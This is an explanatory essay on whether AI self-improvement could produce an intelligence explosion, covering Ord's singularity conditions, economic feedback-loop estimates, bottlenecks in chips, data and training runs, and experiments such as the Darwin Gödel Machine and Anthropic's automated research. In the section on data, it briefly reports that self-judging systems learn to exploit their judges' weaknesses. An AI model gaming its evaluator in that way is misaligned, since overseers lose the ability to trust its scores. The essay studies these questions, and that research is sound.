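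Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for a mathematical singularity when improvement comes in steps. *A* reaches infinity on a fixed date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Generation times of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition, because infinitely many of them fit into two years. But generations can keep getting shorter without meeting it, since times of 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any number of years.

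The size of each gain has little effect on whether a self-improvement loop could reach infinity in a finite time. Even a loop that adds the same small amount each time could do so if it speeds up fast enough. But if the time per generation shrinks only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, even astronomically growing gains won't get it there, because those times have an infinite sum. In practice the time per generation won't shrink to zero, so a literal singularity is very unlikely.

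In 1985, when computing speed was doubling about every two years, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI systems took over the research behind this growth and ran on the computers they improved. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed would be infinite if there were no lower limit on how long a doubling takes.

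Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months. The doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3. The two versions match for the first 45 months, by which time speed has risen sixteenfold. At 48 months, speed becomes infinite in the original version and reaches 32 times its starting level in the limited one. The limited version then grows sixteenfold a year, doubling every three months, so a year later it reaches 512 times its starting speed.

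AI software is already improving quickly. Chan and colleagues start their calculation with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold a year. A loop that doubled efficiency every three months would produce a sixteenfold gain in a year, but the doublings would come only one and a half times as fast. If each generation takes at least three months, a hard takeoff would need much larger gains per generation. A tenfold gain every three months, for example, would multiply efficiency by 10,000 in a year.

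Three months is a realistic figure to test, since Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take that long or longer. Ord estimates that other parts of the loop range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for designing a better training process, to decades for inventing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines. He doubts that the fastest loops can go far alone, because rewriting the software around a model doesn't change the model itself.

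Ord finds it plausible that progress would start at its human pace, then accelerate as machines take over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time can't fall further, growth would settle into a steady but much faster exponential, which would eventually flatten as the software approaches some limit. Anyone watching the accelerating phase could easily mistake it for the approach to a singularity. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept adding ten points a month, for example, *A* would still be finite on every date. Ord also warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration could be dangerous.

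### More researchers, or better ones?

Most of these models measure efficiency rather than intelligence. When *A* doubles, a lab can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher on its chips, or run them twice as fast. Ord therefore says the models describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He treats them as something like a lower bound, since a lab could also use its AI researchers to make their successors more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mix of the two.

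That reasoning depends on extra copies being useful. Forty million researchers who all lack the same crucial insight may achieve little more than twenty million. If so, the models overestimate what efficiency can achieve and underestimate the value of intelligence, which nobody has yet modeled properly.

A logarithmic scale can make explosive growth in intelligence look gradual, but this problem is partly solvable. Taking the logarithm can't remove a singularity, because if a number grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord's test for a singularity therefore gives the same answer on many different scales.

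AI progress can go to infinity on one measure without doing so on others. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake per hundred tasks, then one per thousand, then none. The average number of tasks between mistakes has gone to infinity, while the success rate has risen only from 99% to 100%. Ord points out that a popular measure of AI progress, the length of task that a system can complete, behaves somewhat like this. A system with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system could be far more capable.

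### How strong is the loop today?

The returns to research effort, *r*, determine what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026, revised September), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues at the Elasticity Institute, a new group of economists, model both that stage and the present, when people still do much of the work. They ask when AI progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up without more people or chips.

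Their loop has three links, and its strength is the three multiplied together:

- **Research to software.** How much does software efficiency improve when research effort rises?
- **Software to capability.** How much more capable do models become when software efficiency rises?
- **Capability to research.** How much more research gets done when models become more capable?

Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If the strength, which is the product of the links, is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. In the fully automated case, doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, so the last two links multiply to 1. That leaves only the first link, *r*, so the condition becomes the familiar *r* > 1.

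For the first link, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a value of 1. For the second, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In past data, doubling software efficiency raised the score by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%, because 4.5 such increases roughly double research effort.

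The third link is the hardest to measure, and the authors have only a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The loop's estimated strength is 0.56, and the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

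### Naam's factor of five to ten

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used this model to make a much stronger sceptical claim. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculated that the loop would have to become about five to ten times stronger just to keep itself going. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, because people can add chips and researchers even if the loop is weak.

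The table shows whether the claim holds under different estimates of how much AI helps. It uses Cunningham and colleagues' values for the first two links and their assumption of no productivity gain at the start of the 16 points.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength | Times stronger it must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
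| 1.6-fold | 3% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| 1.3-fold | 1.7% | 0.11 | 9.4 |

Naam's range therefore corresponds to a total gain of 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold. In a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. The bottom of that range supports Naam, and the top suggests a smaller gap.

A good reason to adjust the reported gains downward is that people estimate how much faster they do their own work, but AI research also depends on computing power for experiments, which Claude doesn't supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a percentage gain in labor adds only a third as much to total research effort, a fourfold gain in people's productivity becomes a 1.6-fold gain in research, and a twofold gain becomes 1.3-fold. The loop would then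 need to be about 5 to 11 times stronger, which is almost exactly Naam's range. His figure is a reasonable reading of the period since early 2025.

These results depend heavily on the first link, though. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement in software efficiency, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The tenfold figure would raise the first link from 1 to 2.1, making every loop in the table about twice as strong and putting the fourfold case past the threshold. Faster growth in research effort would lower the first link again, and that may well be happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

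An average over 16 points can also hide a loop that has recently become stronger. Suppose the fourfold gain was 1.25-fold over the first eight points and 3.2-fold over the last eight. The average strength would still be 0.56, but over the last eight points it would be about 0.95, just below the threshold. This split is hypothetical, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each extra point is rising. Chan and colleagues, drawing on the same model, judge that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

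Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but evidence of some has since appeared. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic made about two years of benchmark progress in one year, mostly because of AI assistance. A runaway loop would produce a much larger speed-up.

In a later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argued that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how well AI does real research. Estimates based on benchmark scores put the length of task that AI can reliably complete at 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times what Google found. This is a serious problem for forecasts that extend benchmark trends. But it doesn't weaken the loop any further, because the third link measures how much real research each benchmark point has produced, and that figure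 is already lower if benchmarks exaggerate.

Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's September article, called himself agnostic because the case "necessarily rests on a lot of assumptions". Naam agreed that he could be wrong and that better data were needed. In a July 2026 METR note, two of the model's authors described its calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They considered the third link the most uncertain and concluded that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the obstacles they had considered, such as shortages of data or chips.

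Forecasters have taken a similar view. In an August 2025 study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8%.

### Beyond the threshold

A self-sustaining acceleration need not be a hard takeoff, because feedback must be well above the threshold for explosive growth to transform anything within months. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by economists, notes that if feedback is only just strong enough, the explosion may take many decades to become visible. In the equation used for the tenfold calculation, if *λ* exceeded *β* by 0.01 instead of 0.39, progress would take about 49 years to become ten times faster. Efficiency would have to double 332 times in that period,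 increasing by a factor of about 10^100, and physical limits would end the process long before then.

It also has to stay above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of the training process than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that soon stops. For example, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency. Progress then depends on the parts that AI can't yet improve. *RSI Simulator*, a web game from the investment firm Paradigm, uses the same economic models and also produces such spurts. Its designers think they are likely if computing power remains scarce, but they chose the game's numbers for teaching, so it isn't independent evidence.

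Revenue could keep a weak self-improvement loop going for longer. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the models further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop could push the combined feedback above the threshold even if software alone fell short. But it can run only as fast as companies can build and equip data centers, so it is more likely to sustain growth over years than to produce a leap within weeks.

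The acceleration could also stay narrow. The loop requires only the abilities that help improve AI software, and many of these involve tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. An AI could improve explosively at those tasks while its judgment in medicine or politics, where feedback is slow and unclear, improved at an ordinary pace. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow acceleration could broaden, for instance if a system working only to raise its benchmark scores discovered a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

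## Could shortages of chips, data or time stop it?

The estimate that AI progress could become ten times faster in 17 months assumes that a growing AI workforce never runs short of the other things it needs. These include chips for experiments, data for training and time for both, and some of the work may depend on people for years. How much a shortage would slow self-improvement depends on whether more thinking can make up for it.

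### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Suppose a lab suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers, all of them AI, but no new chips for experiments. If researchers and chips are substitutes, the lab can make up for the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully, running them at a smaller scale and learning more from each result. If they are complements, most of the new researchers will have to wait for chips to become available.

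Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ* (sigma). At 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Above 1, either one can largely replace the other. A standard formula for research output from chips *K* and researchers *L*, with equal weight on each, is

output = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The table holds *K* constant and shows how many times larger the output becomes.

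| *σ* | 1,000 times the researchers | A million times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 | No limit |

Whenever *σ* is below 1, output has a ceiling. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with a *σ* of 0.83, research could run at most about 30 times faster. A shortage of chips would then eventually stop the acceleration, but at that top speed, ten years of progress would take four months. Only a *σ* well below 0.83 would prevent a dramatic speed-up.

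The formula is also hard to believe when the mix of chips and people is very different from today's. The 0.83 row implies that a lab whose only computer was an abacus would have done AI research at most 32 times faster with unlimited modern chips.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of *σ* for leading AI companies. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method was to see how companies' purchases changed as prices changed. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years. A company that can use chips in place of people should respond by buying far more computing per employee, while a company that needs fixed proportions should not. In symbols,

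ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The slope of the line through the data is the estimate of *σ*.

The data consisted of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices came from the cost of renting chips. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

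With these data, the estimate of *σ* was 2.58, implying that chips and researchers are strong substitutes. It fell to −0.10 when Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its leading models. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

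The two versions disagree because one measures the price of a unit of computing and the other measures the price of a near-full-scale experiment. Computing became much cheaper relative to a researcher's salary, and companies bought much more of it, as they would if chips could replace people. But the leading models grew so quickly that a near-full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a salary. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

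The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments must get larger as the leading models do. Suppose a lab's research chips and its largest training run both grow a hundredfold. The lab can run a hundred times as many small tests, if those remain informative. But if a useful test must always use 1% of the computing in the largest run, the lab can run only as many as before. Whitfill and Wu show that in that case, a software-driven explosion could happen only if a fixed number of human researchers could already produce ever-faster growth by themselves. They consider this fairly implausible.

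Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that further research might improve those extrapolations. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips would support more experiments over time. Whitfill and Wu's second version doesn't count this gain, because the same improvements also make training the leading models more efficient, so the ratio doesn't change. A lab could avoid this by aiming at a fixed level of ability for a while, so that its experiments need less computing.

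Neither estimate is strong enough to decide the matter. The second version depends on the number of near-full-scale experiments, but the one-third assumption keeps that number constant in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for 2024, in which OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

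The substitutes result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. In the equal-weights formula, 2.58 implies no ceiling, while 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300-fold. However, the margin of error around 0.89 includes 1.

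Later work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of staff and computing and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling either one alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, the two are complements. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, likewise argue that experiments are the best way to improve on the debate's shaky data.

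The most recent model, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), does not address this problem because it leaves out computing for experiments. Its substitution value describes only how well AI labor can replace human labor. The paper takes a value of 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation and also tests values from 0 to 0.83.

### Data and the need for an outside check

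Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet and from demonstrations by people. According to Chan and colleagues, new internet text will appear too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace of AI progress. People will also struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have. AI companies have therefore turned to data that the models generate. A model attempts many problems, something checks the answers, and the successful attempts become training material for the next version.

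This method suits mathematics and coding because a computer can check the work quickly, by running a program against a set of tests or verifying a formal proof, without waiting for a real-world experiment. A biologist who wants to know whether a molecule slows a disease has to wait for results from cells, animals and eventually patients, and those results are noisy. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades. Every road test of a self-driving car happens in real time and can hurt someone.

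Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement tends to be stronger when the method of checking the work is more reliable. Formal proof checkers are the most reliable, and a model's opinion of its own work is the least. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. In one study in the survey, nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, while accuracy improved less and less consistently.

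The computer scientist Hector Zenil has proved a limit on self-training in an extreme case. If a model trains repeatedly on a mixture of outside data and its own output, and the outside share shrinks toward zero, its output loses variety. Its representation of the world also drifts from the truth, because too little outside data remains to correct it.

When each version of a model trains on the previous version's writing, rare facts can disappear by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents that a model writes, and the next version trains on a thousand of those documents. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next version doesn't learn the fact and can't pass it on. Larger samples slow the loss, but lost facts don't return without fresh data or some other correction.

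The proof assumes that outside information dwindles to nothing and that the model learns by imitating a limited sample of the previous version's output. Today's leading systems don't meet the first assumption, because proof checkers, test suites, experiments and human users all supply outside information. A proof checker that rejects nine attempts out of ten gives the model information it lacked, even if the model wrote every attempt. Zenil's result therefore doesn't show that self-improvement must fail in mathematics or coding. It is more relevant to systems that judge their own work, which Chen and colleagues report learn to exploit their judges' weaknesses.

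AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology. An agent can change a training program, run it and quickly see whether the result improved. But Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organization GovAI, told Transformer that the work also involves many skills for which little data exists, such as coordinating dozens of research projects or running enormous computing clusters. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, training would need months of recordings and the first attempt would fail. He thinks many such small delays would add several years to a takeoff.

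Davidson expects better learning methods to overcome a shortage of data quickly. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so learning from little data is possible. But the teenager has already spent about 16 years learning how objects and people move, and the example doesn't show that an AI system would find such a method within months. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, but there are limits to what money can do. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, said the work depends on scarce experts and warned that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

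### Tasks that only people can do

If AI can do only part of the research, the remaining human work may eventually limit the overall pace. Suppose automated and human tasks are complements, with equal weight and an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 0.5. When AI and human labor are equal, 1% more AI labor raises research output by 0.5%. When there is ten times as much AI labor as human labor, another 1% adds only 0.09%, and at a hundred times it adds 0.01%.

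The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call this effect "endogenous dampening". Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek write in a World Commerce Review column that it would cause AI-driven growth to trail off across a whole economy.

In the column's own model, growth would become explosive if AI took over only 13% of tasks in every sector. Research on computer hardware matters especially, because its returns have diminished less than those of other fields. Automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. But the 13% figure comes from a formula with *σ* = 1, which assumes there are no bottlenecks of the Jones and Tonetti kind.

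Davidson and his co-authors accept that such bottlenecks are important but show that fast enough automation of new tasks can offset them. As Chan and colleagues describe the result, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle trigger an explosion even if humans still had to do some tasks. This is a mathematical possibility, and there are no data yet on which tasks will remain unautomated or for how long. Hardware progress also depends on manufacturing and construction that take years, so the result gives little support to a takeoff within weeks.

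Fast automation helps because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task can have ten times as many human researchers. With unlimited AI labor and no substitution between tasks, research could then run up to ten times faster, or a hundred times faster if AI does 99%. If plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work, these limits rise to about 370-fold and 130,000-fold, using Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the degree of substitution.

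Tadepalli holds the number of chips constant and tests whether automation is moving fast enough for progress to accelerate without end. This happens only if two numbers both exceed 1. The first compares how fast the share of tasks only humans can do is shrinking with how fast research effort is growing. The second compares how fast AI labor is becoming more efficient with the same growth in research effort, and is close to the returns to research effort, *r*. Without efficiency gains, an AI that could do every task would spread the same limited computing over more tasks.

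Tadepalli estimates the share of human-only tasks from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and from the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's tests. Each time the length AI can manage doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work. The central estimates are 3.45 for automation and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. In 49% of them, both numbers exceeded 1. Automation fell short in 14%, and efficiency fell short in 44%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

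This suggests that tasks that are hard to automate are a smaller obstacle than slow efficiency gains, but the method treats the length of a task as its difficulty. It assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A system that completes week-long programming jobs might still be unable to choose what to research next, even if that takes a person only an afternoon. The automation estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls from 3.45 to about 0.5 when Tadepalli's lowest values are used for both substitution and how quickly long tasks become rare.

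### Waiting for training runs

Even with plenty of chips, data and AI labor, a lab has to wait for its training runs to finish. The largest can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues think they are probably the most important of the slow processes.

Further training or better supporting tools can improve a model after its main training run, and this takes less time than training a new one. But nobody knows how much a model can improve this way before it needs replacing.

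The other way is to make the run itself more efficient. In Chan and colleagues' scenario, software becomes 512 times as efficient in about 17 months. If the lab used all of that gain to shorten training, it could retrain a model of the same ability in about four hours instead of three months. But a lab that wants better models has to use some of the gain to improve ability. If it split the gain evenly between speed and ability, a run would take four days and use about 23 times as much effective computing.

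That would remove most of the delay, but only near the end. The scenario assumes that each improvement feeds into the next without a wait, but in the early months the lab would still have to wait for long training runs. AI has begun to shorten these runs. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, which would save less than a day on a three-month run.

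### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert combined several of these limits into a general case against a fast takeoff. He accepted that AI had become central to AI development and expected rapid progress for a year or more. But he called self-improvement "lossy" because friction reduces the gain from each round.

Lambert's first objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but a better score doesn't always make a more useful model. The best researchers make many ideas work together without making anything else worse. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in getting the last 1–3% of performance.

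He also doubts that a lab can direct thousands of agents at one problem. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to reach the same limit soon, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. A smaller obstacle is that people decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing, and they are unlikely to give it all to AI.

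The most direct reply came from readers of Interconnects. One asked whether much AI research could eventually become tasks that are easy to verify, since labs could then use huge numbers of agents without much friction. Another asked whether the friction is permanent or would lessen as models get better at dividing up research. Recent figures suggest it is lessening, at least for supervision. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Lambert's essay described a limit on how many agents a person could direct, and that limit moved within months.

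The figures aren't evidence against Lambert's point about narrow goals, because an agent can finish its assigned work without good ideas about what to work on. But a takeoff could happen despite considerable friction. A reader replying to an earlier Lambert essay in Interconnects guessed that, once AI could do all the engineering, people without AI help might need only about five years to automate the rest of AI research. If AI made that work five times faster, even after losses to friction, it would take one year. Lambert's argument is persuasive against a leap within days, but it doesn't show that progress must stay close to linear.

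### Which limits have evidence behind them

The need for an outside check has the most direct evidence, since experiments show that self-improvement weakens without one. It is also the limit that matters least for coding, where checks are plentiful. For chips, the only direct evidence is Whitfill and Wu's spending data, which support opposite conclusions. Three-month training runs do exist, but it is conjecture that they would hold back a lab trying to work around them. It is also conjecture that humans will still have to do certain research tasks, and that automation will outpace those tasks. A takeoff within days would need a way around the training runs even if no other shortage slowed it.

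## What has happened when AI systems were set to improve AI?

Several research groups and companies have built small versions of the self-improvement loop and measured the results. AI systems have made large gains on tasks where a computer can score every attempt, but have done much worse when they had to judge the quality of the work themselves. None of these experiments has shown gains that keep speeding up over many generations, which a hard takeoff would need.

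### Programs that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the change would raise its expected score. Part of the program searches for such proofs, and it continues searching after each rewrite. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable version could not be built until language models became capable agents, and the systems that followed dropped the requirement for proof.

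Requiring proof that a change would help was impractical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool may help in one setup but confuse the agent in another, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen. The paper's system makes the change without a proof and then tests the result.

It starts with a single coding agent, which has two parts. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chooses what to do, and an ordinary Python program around it supplies instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. A cycle goes like this:

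1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own program, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
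5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles, which took about two weeks. The agents invented practical improvements, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. On SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports in open-source software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

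| Test | Model inside the agent | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The language model stayed the same throughout each run, so all of the improvement came from the program around it. The second and third rows show results for the finished agent with a different model inside. The inventions still helped, so they weren't useful only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself.

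The Polyglot run also shows how scores from a loop like this can overstate its improvement. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, but the gain on the full test was about a third smaller. Picking the best of many agents on a short test favors the lucky ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

People chose the tests, the model and the rules for picking parent agents, and the system could not change them. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they left that for future work because training is expensive. They acknowledge that the underlying model limits what their system can do, and that its best agent still trailed the best proprietary ones.

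Later systems have changed other parts of the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how productive all their descendants are. This makes sense if a mediocre agent can have excellent offspring. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a task rather than between cycles. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, with gains in more than one field. All three systems modify the software around a language model.

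### Making training code faster

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better programs in a similar way. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each variant, and the search continues from the promising ones. Google used it on its own training code and got the 1% cut in a language model's training time that Whitfill and Wu cite. This is a real self-improvement loop, because faster training helps Google build the next model. But halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of that size, each from an inefficiency that nobody had fixed yet. People also had to choose the code and supply the test.

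Anthropic reports much larger gains on a test that it repeats with every new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, but doesn't estimate what a person could achieve in a week.

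AlphaEvolve's 1% gain and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup came from much the same kind of work, and much of the difference is due to the starting code. Anthropic warns that the size of Mythos Preview's speedup depends on how much the original code could be improved, and that it doesn't represent a real-world gain in training speed. Google's engineers had presumably already tuned their production code, which left much less to improve.

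Comparing successive Claude models is more informative, since they all face the same task. The speedup grew about 17-fold in 11 months, or roughly 30% a month. Data Science Dojo reports a 69.61-fold speedup for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on what appears to be the same test. That is about a third more than Mythos Preview achieved two months earlier, so growth may have slowed, which wouldn't be surprising because a program can run only as fast as its chips allow. Each model also starts from the same slow code, so the gains don't accumulate as they would in a self-improvement loop.

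### Research with a score attached

Anthropic has also had Claude agents carry out a whole research project, published in April 2026, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

Anthropic scored the work on a scale with a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

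share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the humans would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. A company can buy this kind of research at that price and run as much of it in parallel as its chips allow. The result doesn't show that an agent is four times as good as a researcher per hour, because the agents had ten times as many hours, assuming the two researchers worked 40-hour weeks.

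The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The more serious limitation is that the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A self-improvement loop needs discoveries that work on the next full-sized model.

Anthropic calls the project open-ended. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, group it with automatically scored tasks because the agents always had a score to raise. Their description seems more accurate, since the agents could choose their methods freely but never had to decide what would count as an answer.

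In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested research judgment more directly, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models everything up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

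These were all moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would beat the researcher at most steps only if the researcher chose badly at more than two-thirds of them. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months suggests that the models' judgment is improving, though another Claude judged the results.

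### Research without a score

Developers have submitted papers written by a few AI systems to scientific conferences. Three papers by The AI Scientist-v2 went through blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence of research ability. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and acceptance depends partly on chance. When the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

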